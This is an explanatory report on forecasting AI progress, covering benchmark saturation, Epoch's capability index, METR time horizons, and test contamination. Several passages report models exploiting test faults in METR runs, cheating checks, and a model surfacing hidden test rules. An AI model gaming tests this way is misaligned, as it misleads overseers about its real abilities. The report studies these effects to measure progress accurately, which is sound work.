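FrontierMath Tier 4 went from nearly unsolved to saturated in little more than a year. Epoch AI released it in July 2025. That autumn, GPT-5 Pro solved six of its 48 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and in the first half of 2026 Epoch AI measured 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98%. Part of the rise comes from a better test, because a correction in June 2026 removed five problems. According to the wiki systems-analysis.ru, the main score covers only the private problems, which are 41 of the remaining 43. On that count, a score of 98% means that Astra failed one problem, and only a score of 100% would be higher.

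ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 and its successor one year and one day later. In December 2025, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2.

| Benchmark | Released | Score on the way | Turning point | Time from release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | 13% in autumn 2025 | 98% in September 2026 | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 37.6% in December 2025 | successor in March 2026 | 12 months |
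| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 80.9% at the end of 2025 | OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026 | 18 months |

Only the first of these turning points is strictly saturation. A new version of a test can appear while the old one still works, and OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified because it no longer trusted the scores. The effect on a forecaster is similar in each case, because people turn to other tests and new scores on the old one become rarer or harder to interpret.

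In all three cases, a one-year forecast made on release day would have come due at or before the turning point, and a two-year forecast would have come due after it. For longer lead times, it makes more sense to forecast when the score will pass 50% or 80% than what it will be on a fixed date, though such a forecast doesn't cover progress after that point. Less famous tests may last longer. Nearly half of the benchmarks over five years old in Akhtar and colleagues' sample were not highly saturated.

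### Why do new tests start so low?

Like the designers of ARC-AGI-3, those of some other tests looked for tasks that AI still failed. The clearest case is a set of 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unresolved in August 2026. Adamczewski and Bloom write in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Bloom chose them from 652 open problems for their difficulty and mathematical interest. A system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%) with a budget of $300 per problem.

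The list included only open problems, so it left out any that AI had already solved. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* gives Bloom's rough estimate that AI had solved three to five Erdős problems of this calibre by August. Adding these back and counting solutions by any AI system would raise the launch score from 2 out of 68 (3%) to between 5 out of 71 (7%) and 7 out of 73 (10%), even though AI's abilities would be the same.

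Keeping only the tasks that a model fails also makes its launch score misleadingly low, because some of those failures are bad luck. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each of 1,000 candidate tasks, and the designers keep the 700 or so that it fails on a single attempt. Its launch score is 0%, but on a second attempt it would solve about 30% of the same tasks, as would another model of equal ability. A forecaster who sees 0% in March and 30% in June would mistake this for a breakthrough, although nothing has improved. Designers can shrink the effect by letting several models try each task several times, but this selects even more strongly for tasks that are hard for AI, some of which may remain unsolved for years.

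The first slope on a new test therefore mixes real progress with the end of the bad luck for the models that the tasks were chosen to defeat, and nobody can separate the two from the scores alone. It is safer to measure the slope between two models released after the designers fixed the tasks, since nobody chose the tasks to defeat either one. But waiting for the second model uses up part of the time before the test is saturated, which may be only a year in total.

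### Joining many tests on one scale

If single tests are too short-lived for a three-year trend, forecasters can link them in a chain. Some models have taken both an old test and a newer, harder one, and their results show how much harder the new one is. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked this out at Epoch AI together with researchers from Google DeepMind. They borrowed the idea from item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. Their equation is

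score = σ(α(C - D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability grows. When C equals D, the model scores 50%.

In an invented example of how the link works, an old model has taken only the old test, a new model has taken only the new test, and a middle model has taken both.

| | Old test | New test | Capability C |
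|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | no score | 0 |
| Middle model | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| New model | no score | 73% | 5 |

To fix the scale's starting point, let the old test have difficulty 0. For simplicity, let both tests have slope 1. The logit of each score is then C - D.

1. The old model's 50% has a logit of 0, so its capability is 0.
2. The middle model's 88% on the old test has a logit of 2, so its capability is 2.
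3. Its 12% on the new test has a logit of -2. As 2 - D = -2, the new test has difficulty 4.
4. The new model's 73% has a logit of 1, so its capability is 4 + 1 = 5.

So the new model is 5 units above the old one, although they never took the same test. Neither test alone could have measured this distance, because by the equation the new model would score 99.3% on the old test and the old model would score 1.8% on the new one.

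With real data the slopes are also unknown, so linking the two tests requires at least two models with scores on both. Those scores need to be well away from 0% and 100%, where luck affects the logit most. An error in the middle model's estimated capability would also shift the estimates for the new test and the new model.

Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, keeping only models with at least four scores. They set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019, to 0 and its slope to 1. The fit did not use the models' release dates. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

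### The forecast for October 2028

To make the forecast, Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to the models that set a new record for capability when they came out. The line rises by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Three more years add 1.65 units, and they predict that the best model of October 2028 will be at about 4.4. A straight line is reasonable because capability has no upper limit.

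The result depends on how far back the data goes. The main analysis uses only data from 2023 onwards. Including the sparser data from earlier years lowers the slope to 0.42 units a year and the forecast to about 3.8, a difference of more than a year's progress. The paper also finds that progress may have sped up in April 2024, from 0.35 units a year to 0.69. Three years at the faster rate would take the best model from GPT-5's level to about 4.7.

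But the method for finding such bends gives false alarms. When Ho and colleagues tried it on invented data with no bend, it detected one 38% of the time on average.

They also ran a back-test from September 2024, just before the first reasoning models appeared. A straight line fitted at that point would have been slightly too low over the following year. They chose the date because it was a bad time to forecast, so the small error is encouraging. But this is one test over one year, and the published forecast covers three years.

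### From this scale to the ECI

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same equation but shifts and stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains. Judging by the capabilities that Ho and colleagues give for these two models, one unit on their scale equals roughly 24 to 29 ECI points. The index now combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and gives each model a 90% interval as well as a score.

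Some tests saturate faster than others because their slopes are steeper. ARC-AGI-1 and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale, but the slope of ARC-AGI-1 is more than twice as steep.

| Best model's ECI | Expected score, ARC-AGI-1 | Expected score, WeirdML |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 25% | 39% |
| 150 | 72% | 59% |
| 165 | 98% | 83% |

The first two rows come from Epoch AI, and the third follows from the equation. A model needs about 13 more ECI points to get from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI-1, and about 35 on WeirdML. If the best ECI rises by about 15 points a year, that takes about ten months on ARC-AGI-1 and more than two years on WeirdML. Someone who wants a single test for a two-year forecast should look for one with a shallow slope, although it will measure small differences less precisely.

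Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results arrive, and its *FAQ* says that a model's value can shift even if nobody has tested the model again. A forecast of 180 ECI points for 2028 should therefore state which edition of the index will be used to judge it.

### Is one number enough?

The equation assumes that a model that is better at one thing is better at everything. This holds well enough for Ho and colleagues to predict most scores. On benchmarks with more than 25 results, their predictions explain an average of 71% of the variation. But the errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

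The assumption of a single capability fails when AI is compared with people. Most people solve nearly all the ARC-AGI puzzles but do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, and many models show the reverse pattern. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, replaces the single capability with four: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, work as an agent, and old question-and-answer tests. The four-capability model predicted scores left out of the fit much better than the single-capability model did. However, the calculation settled on one set of four capabilities only after the team added assumptions, such as that each new model in a series probably improves on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs ranked the human groups differently.

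In these results, AI has passed every human group on scientific knowledge, but human experts still lead on abstract puzzles. A forecast of the overall index can therefore be right even if the skill a reader cares about is a year or more ahead of or behind the index.

### Is there enough overlap?

Only about 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs in Ho and colleagues' data have a score, and only 6% do in the larger table behind the four-skill version. The eight benchmarks that best define the old question-and-answer skill have scores only for models from mid-2024 or earlier. The distance from those tests to today's best models therefore has to be estimated through a series of intermediate models, and an error at any step affects every later estimate.

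Even so, the growth rate seems fairly robust. Ho and colleagues dropped random groups of benchmarks 100 times and refitted the scale each time. The median slope was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64. This shows that no small group of benchmarks drives the trend, but it can't reveal a bias that all the benchmarks share, such as too much mathematics and too little everyday office work.

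### What lies above the hardest test?

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the index as "saturation-proof", which is true only as long as somebody keeps adding harder tests. Suppose a fourth invented model takes the new 300-question test from the earlier example. Its estimated capability is 8.6 if it gets 297 questions right and 9.7 if it gets 299 right. That difference of 1.1 units equals two years of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues found. Epoch AI guards against this by including a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, so a model that saturated every test would get no ECI.

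The difficulty of the newest tests is also uncertain, because nearly all models score close to zero on them. Ho and colleagues think this makes the tests look harder than they are. Their forecast of 4.4 for 2028 therefore falls on a part of the scale that has hardly any reliable measurements yet, and whether it comes true will depend partly on tests that nobody has written.

The figure 4.4 also doesn't correspond to any particular ability. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ, where the size of an interval depends on the statistical model behind the scale. Ho and colleagues' checks support the comparison. When they replaced the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, it fitted the data equally well. The data therefore don't show which shape is right, although the choice affects how far apart two AI models appear. Steady growth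 of 0.55 units a year might look like acceleration or slowdown on another scale that fits just as well.

One way to give the points a meaning is to tie them to something outside the tests. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, link a similar difficulty scale to the time that people need for each task. Ho and colleagues do something comparable with METR's time horizon. They fitted a formula to models that have both measurements:

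time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C - 4.58)

Capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon for models left out of the fit. The forecast for October 2028 is a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The formula gives about 17 weeks for a capability of 4.5 if a week has 168 hours. METR counts working time, and in 40-hour weeks the same horizon is about 70 weeks, or well over a year of full-time work. The best model in the data had a capability of only 2.65, for which the formula gives a horizon of three hours.

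## Can the length of tasks replace test scores?

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a probability of 50% or 80%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It uses human working time because hours, unlike points on a capability scale, have a meaning outside the test. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains that length should matter because AI agents seem to have more trouble stringing many actions together than with any single step. In METR's data, the time experts needed for a task strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it.

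### How METR measures a time horizon

The method has five steps.

1. Collect tasks of very different lengths. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in the research paper of the same title, used 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. Have skilled people do the tasks, and record how long they take.
3. Have the model attempt each task several times, and record its successes.
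4. Fit a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time.
5. Find the task lengths at which the curve passes 50% and 80%.

No existing test was easy enough for GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and hard enough for the models of 2025. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that researchers combined three sets of tasks by measuring how long each task takes a person. One set has 66 small steps in software work that each take 1 to 30 seconds. RE-Bench supplies research problems that take about eight hours, and HCAST adds varied technical tasks. In one task, the solver writes code that matches payments across currencies and time zones without counting any twice. Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph*, which criticizes the method, reports that people took 23 hours and 37 minutes on average.

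METR times people who have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They get the same instructions as the model and work as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. The model gets six attempts at each task, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

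A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long the model works. The model is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it solves.

### A worked example

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes on METR's original tasks and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The figures are in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. They are enough to recover the whole curve, whose formula is

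p = σ(β × (ln h - ln t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With times in minutes, h is 289. At 27 minutes p is 80%, which has a logit of 1.386:

1.386 = β × ln(289 / 27) = β × 2.371

β = 0.585

For a one-hour task, the same formula gives

logit(p) = 0.585 × ln(289 / 60) = 0.92

p = 1 / (1 + exp(-0.92)) = 71%

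Each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by a third. Because the odds fall this slowly, the two horizons of one model can differ by a factor of almost eleven.

GPT-5, from August 2025, had horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. The same calculation for both models gives these success rates:

| Human time | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
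|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% | 85% |
| 1 hour | 66% | 71% |
| 8 hours | 26% | 43% |

The 50% horizon more than doubled between the two models, but nearly all of the gain was on long tasks. Success rose by only five points on one-hour tasks and didn't rise on 15-minute tasks. The 50% horizon is therefore of little use for judging whether AI can be trusted with short jobs.

A success rate of 50% is also an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

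### Why does a scale without a ceiling still run out?

Unlike a test score, which can't exceed 100%, the horizon has no built-in maximum, because tasks can always be longer. But estimating the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time requires failures as well as successes, so METR can't reliably measure the horizon of a model that completes nearly all the tasks in its set, including the longest.

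Suppose a set contains ten tasks of about 16 hours and nothing longer, and that β is the same as for Opus 4.5. A model with a 20-hour horizon should solve 53% of those ten tasks, and one with a 60-hour horizon should solve 68%, so tripling the horizon adds only one or two solved tasks. More attempts at the same tasks help only a little, because a model tends to succeed or fail consistently at a given task.

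METR has tried to keep its tasks long enough to measure new models. In January 2026 it released a larger set, Time Horizon 1.1, which raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models (METR, 2026). The larger set reached the limit of what it could reliably measure a little over three months later. By 8 May, METR had added the Mythos preview, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on these tasks.

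Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replies that the tasks are too short only at a 50% success rate, and that they still leave plenty of room to measure progress at 80% or 95%. He is right about 80%, because the Mythos preview's 80% horizon was about three hours, well within the range that the tasks cover. The 80% horizon is therefore the better choice for a forecast that somebody will have to check.

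Horizons at much higher success rates are hard to measure. The curve for Opus 4.5 puts the 95% horizon at about two minutes and the 99% horizon at about seven seconds, but hardly any data support the curve there. A few broken tasks would keep even a perfect model below 99%. METR says that measuring the 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

### Three doubling times

METR plots each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons, so the fitted horizon doubles at regular intervals. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, for 2019 to 2025. Using the January 2026 tasks, METR gets 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for models released since 2024.

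These rates look fairly similar on a chart, but over three years they lead to completely different forecasts. The horizon grows by a factor of 2^(days ahead / doubling time):

| Period used | Doubling time | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 207 days | 3.4x | 12x | 39x |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9x | 48x | 330x |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17x | 290x | 5,100x |

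In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours. Three years later, the horizon would be about 12 working weeks at the slowest rate, about two working years at the middle rate, and about 30 working years at the fastest. All three projections extrapolate the same chart and differ only in the year in which the line starts.

The longest period has the most data, but it includes models that could only do tasks of a few seconds. The shortest period fits recent progress best, but it covers only about two years of models, so a three-year forecast would extend further ahead than the data go back. There is also evidence of a recent speed-up from outside METR. Ho and colleagues found signs of one in April 2024 on their capability scale, although their method for detecting speed-ups often gives false alarms.

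Newer results can't settle which rate is right. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts GPT-5's horizon at three hours on the newer tasks, so Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon implies two doublings in half a year, or one every 90 days. But METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Even if the GPT-5 figure were exact, the doubling time between the two models could be anywhere from about 40 to 245 days, a range that includes all three rates.

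Forecasts of dates vary much less. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, task length reaches a month in January 2027 at the fastest rate, June 2027 at the middle rate and April 2028 at the slowest. A forecast of "a month of work some time between early 2027 and spring 2028" covers all three rates and is still precise enough to plan with. The uncertain starting point widens the range further.

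### How uncertain is a single horizon?

The interval for Opus 4.6 spans 3.7 doublings, which is 11 months of progress at the fastest rate and more than two years at the slowest. Lee reports that David Rein of METR has stressed how noisy the estimate is. The model is above the earlier trend, but Lee points out that nobody can tell whether this is due to faster progress or chance.

How cheating is scored can matter even more. In June 2026, METR gave three estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. They differ in how METR scored runs in which the model exploited a fault in the test instead of doing the task. Counting these runs as successes rather than failures raises the horizon. Near the top of the scale, where a few tasks decide the result, the highest estimate is about 25 times the lowest. METR doesn't consider any of the three robust.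 A forecast of the horizon in 2028 should therefore specify how cheating will be scored, because otherwise two people with different forecasts could both claim to be right about the same model.

Mistakes in the analysis have mattered less. In March 2026 METR corrected an error, which cut recent horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. The doubling times of 131 and 89 days date from before the correction.

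The human times are another source of error. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people, drawn from its own peers. METR says its times are probably too long, because its testers don't know the project as well as a professional who works on it every day. If professionals need half as long for every task, all the horizons should be halved, but the doubling time stays the same.

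The error distorts the trend only if it changes with the length of the task. If a task that METR lists as ten times as long as another really takes only six times as long, a doubling time of 131 days would become 168 days. Such an error is plausible because knowing a project may save more time on a long task than on a short one. But METR also leaves failed human attempts out of its averages, which could make the hardest tasks look shorter than they are and cause an error in the opposite direction.

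Nearly all of these tasks have a clear goal that a program can check. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with horizons of very different lengths. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, horizons measured on companies' own research are far below the projected ones.

### METR's newest measurements

On 20 November 2026, METR updated its evidence with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports results on tasks related to AI research and development. Some of the new tasks take people far longer than the old ones, and some are more open-ended. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

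Models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works better for programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, than for tasks like choosing a research direction. A single horizon calculated from both kinds of task would depend heavily on how many of each METR included.

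METR has also tried measuring in money instead of hours. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes its "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper only below that budget. METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two since May 2024.

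METR estimates that people spend about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each further 1% of speed. Six AI models could spend up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved the best result, a speed-up of about 1.5%. This measure can't run out of long tasks, because the contest can continue as long as somebody finds improvements. But it covers only one project, METR calls its estimate of the human cost very uncertain, and a single round of results can't show a trend.

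### Exponential growth or an S-curve?

Extending a straight line on METR's chart assumes that the doubling time won't change. In a February 2026 preprint, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani dispute this, arguing that the same data fit a curve that soon levels off. They fitted a logistic curve of horizon against release date to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025, and estimated the curve's ceiling from the data. Their fit put the inflection point, where growth in minutes per month starts to fall, at 6 June 2025.

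A logistic curve is halfway to its ceiling at its inflection point, which this one reaches in early June 2025. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a time horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes on the original tasks, and Grok 4, from July, had 1 hour 50 minutes. The curve must therefore have been at roughly 100 minutes in early June, which puts its ceiling at about three and a half hours.

Opus 4.5 had already passed that level. METR published its horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes in December 2025, seven weeks before the preprint's date, but the model isn't among the preprint's 15 models. One noisy measurement wouldn't be enough to reject the curve, but Opus 4.6 is stronger evidence because even the lower end of its interval is 5 hours. The newer tasks give somewhat longer horizons than the original ones, but if the ceiling rose by the same proportion as GPT-5's horizon, it would still be only about four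 and a half hours.

The simple S-curve fit well partly because Ge and colleagues measured error in minutes. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, so the S-curve typically missed by about 5 minutes and the exponential by about 18. When error is measured in minutes, the early models barely affect the fit. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, so a curve that put it at zero would miss by less than the S-curve's typical error. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts the same for GPT-4 as for GPT-5. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, and that they measured the fit on the same data they used to draw the curves.

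Their second model, which is harder to dismiss, treats a system's capability as the product of two parts, the base model and its training to reason at length. Each part follows its own S-curve. The base model's curve reaches its inflection point in November 2024, shortly after the first reasoning model came out, and the reasoning curve reaches its own in June 2026. This model and METR's exponential give similar forecasts until about 3 July 2026. After that, the exponential keeps rising and the two-part curve levels off.

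Results from the first half of 2026 were higher than either forecast. Starting from GPT-5's three hours on the newer tasks, a doubling every 207 days gives about five and a half hours in February 2026 and nine in July. METR's central estimate for February was already 12 hours, though five and a half is just inside the interval. The two curves predicted similar growth, which proved too slow, so the results count against both the old doubling time and the S-curve.

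The second half of the year is the main test of whether growth has plateaued, and that test has barely begun. METR's November finding that some capabilities still grow exponentially is evidence against a plateau that began in the summer. But a doubling every 207 days would lengthen the horizon by a factor of only 1.6 between 3 July and 20 November, and METR's uncertainty intervals for the best models are much wider than that.

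METR explains in general terms why it doesn't fit a logistic curve, without naming the preprint. It says that it has seen no sign of slowing, and that early data can't determine the ceiling of a logistic curve, a problem that forecasts of percentage scores share. The second point is a good reason to distrust any particular ceiling, including three and a half hours. It isn't evidence that there is no ceiling, because early data couldn't reveal one that is still far off. Ge and colleagues also say that data alone aren't enough to choose between the two shapes.

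Growth could also be faster than exponential, with each doubling taking less time than the last. The faulty graph in *AI 2027* showed such a curve, and a commenter on tdo's post read from it an 80% horizon of four hours for the end of 2025. Opus 4.5 reached an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. METR had found that an exponential fitted the years up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date.

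Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that whether progress is called "exponential" also depends on the unit. In the formula of Ho and colleagues, the logarithm of the horizon rises in proportion to capability, so a horizon that doubles regularly means steady linear progress on their scale. A plateau, however, would show on both scales.

Ge and colleagues' best argument doesn't depend on their fitted dates. They prove that if several technologies multiply each other's effect, and each follows an S-curve that starts after the one before, the total grows roughly exponentially until the last one levels off. Past data would look much the same whether or not another technology was on the way. Anyone who extends METR's line by three years therefore assumes that another technology will take over when reasoning training stops adding much. By their account, this has happened once in the period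 METR covers, when reasoning training took over from larger training runs, and one case is weak evidence of how often it will happen again.

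## How do leaked questions, faulty questions and test settings distort a trend?

Every method of extending a trend assumes that scores rise because AI systems get better, but scores also rise when test questions get into training data, when someone fixes a faulty test, or when testers give a model more memory or a larger budget. These effects do little harm to a forecast if they stay the same from year to year, because they shift the whole trend line without changing its slope. If an effect grows or appears suddenly, it changes the slope, and the forecast extends the distortion along with the real progress.

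### How do test questions get into training data?

Contamination can happen without bad intent. Companies train models on large parts of the web, and people quickly copy new benchmarks into code repositories, forums and other datasets, as *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes. A developer who filters out the original file can easily miss a copy with reworded questions.

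SWE-bench Verified is especially exposed because its tasks come from public projects, whose repairs and release notes were online before the benchmark existed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 was given each task and its human repair, then had 15 turns to question three other models for details. All three, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the human repair or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash recited a task's repair, including the line numbers, when given only the task's identification number. OpenAI concludes that rising scores increasingly reflect exposure to the test, but doesn't estimate how many points the exposure adds.

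Developers can also fit a model to a test without training on its questions. When many teams work to improve the same score, they keep the techniques that happen to suit that test. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) compares the result to contamination. Some teams go further and train on new questions in the same style. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls this "benchmaxxing" and uses "benchleaking" for cases where the test's own questions enter the training data.

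To look for such tuning, the paper compared two models' scores on 89 programming tasks with their scores on versions of the same tasks with changed requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. The drops are consistent with tuning to the original tasks, but the altered tasks may also be harder. The comparison didn't include a model known to be untuned, whose scores would have shown how much harder they were.

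### How can outsiders detect it?

Outsiders rarely see a company's training data, so they look for traces of it in what a model writes. The most direct trace is a test question that the model recites when it was not in the prompt. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested four public base models, which have been through pre-training but not the later stages of training. Each model got a few solved examples and a question, and could keep writing after its answer. Some then wrote other questions from the same test. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced four programming exercises in their original order, including the misspelling "examble".

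The team counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question and its reference answer. It then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question wrong. HumanEval consists of short programming exercises, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems.

| Base model | HumanEval leaked | GSM8K leaked | Average score | Leaked questions marked wrong |
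|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

The last column doesn't measure what the models can do. ERNIE's HumanEval score falls from 100% to 3.7%, although a model this good at other tests could surely solve many of the exercises without having seen them. But the strict rule misses questions that a model knows only in part or in different wording. It can also raise false alarms, as in WinoGrande, where it flags 12% to 15% of the questions as leaked for all four models. Those questions come in nearly identical pairs, so a model that has just read one can produce the other.

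Testing models on new questions similar to the old ones can reveal leakage without relying on recitation. In 2024 researchers wrote GSM1k, a set of new problems in the style of GSM8K, and compared models' scores on the two. If both sets are equally hard, a model that does worse on the new one has probably seen the old one. But if the new questions are harder, scores can drop in the same way without any leakage. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that a 2025 study did something similar with MMLU and found clear signs that the original questions had leaked to the models it tested.

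Dated questions let testers check for leaks without writing a new copy of the test. LiveCodeBench collects programming problems along with their release dates, so testers can check whether a model does worse on problems published after its training data ends. *InteractBench* (2026) applied a related check to its own programming problems, dropping the older ones year by year. The average scores of six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, changed gradually, with no sudden fall. This suggests there was no single big leak at a particular time, but leaks spread over many years would also produce a gradual change. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) adds that a recent publication date alone doesn't make a test clean, because a new problem can be an old one in different words.

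Keeping the questions private is the strongest protection against leaks, but it still matters who has access. Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

A contamination check that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model wasn't trained on the test questions, particularly for models that reason at length. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports experiments in which models were deliberately trained on test questions and then checked for signs of it. Later reinforcement learning hid the signs, and training an advanced reasoning model on worked solutions left hardly any signs to detect.

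### When does contamination change the slope?

Suppose that AI's true ability, the share of questions it could solve without having seen them, rises from 40% to 50% in a year. A model that has memorised a share m of the questions gets all of those right, and the usual proportion of the others:

score = m + (1 - m) × ability

If a model has memorised 10% of the questions and can solve 40% of the rest, it scores 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 46%. The table also extends each pair of scores by two years, using a straight line on the logit scale.

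| Memorised share | First score | Score a year later | Rise | Forecast two years after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 50% | 10 points | 69% |
| 10% in both years | 46% | 55% | 9 points | 72% |
| 0%, then 20% | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 88% |

Constant contamination raises the level and slightly flattens the slope, because memorised questions leave less room for improvement. Growing contamination doubles the apparent trend.

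The forecast of 88% could still come true. If the memorised share keeps growing by 20 points a year, it will reach 60% by the forecast date, and with a true ability of 69% the formula gives a score of 88%. The forecast would then be right about the score but 19 points too high for ability. If the memorised share stays at 20%, the score will be only 75%, and the forecast will be too high for both.

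We can tell these cases apart by giving both an old and a new model a fresh test of equal difficulty. With constant contamination, the old test's score is 6 points above the fresh test's in the first year and 5 points above it in the next. With growing contamination, the gap rises from 0 to 10 points. Measuring the gap for only one model can't show whether it is changing.

There are reasons to expect the effect of contamination to grow. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* cites a 2024 study that found contamination increasing over time. It also notes that larger models memorise more text word for word, so the share of a benchmark that models have memorised can rise even if the leaked text stays the same.

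Despite its title, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* has little evidence about change over time. Its four base models come from four developers, so the table shows differences between companies rather than a growing problem. The paper also compares two models from one developer, Kimi K3 and its successor K3.1 Pro, on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents do on a computer. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach without giving any vocal ranges. When asked to list its instructions, K3.1 Pro included all four ranges that the hidden tests check. While solving tasks normally, it mentioned such hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for K3. The increase is hard to dismiss, although an automatic judge made these counts and a model could guess some rules, such as common vocal ranges, from general knowledge.

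The frontier score is more vulnerable to contamination than an average because it is simply the highest score any model gets, even if leaked questions inflated it. Among the four base models, for example, the frontier score would be ERNIE's 85.2, but ERNIE comes last when the leaked questions are counted as wrong.

### Do scores on old questions predict scores on new ones?

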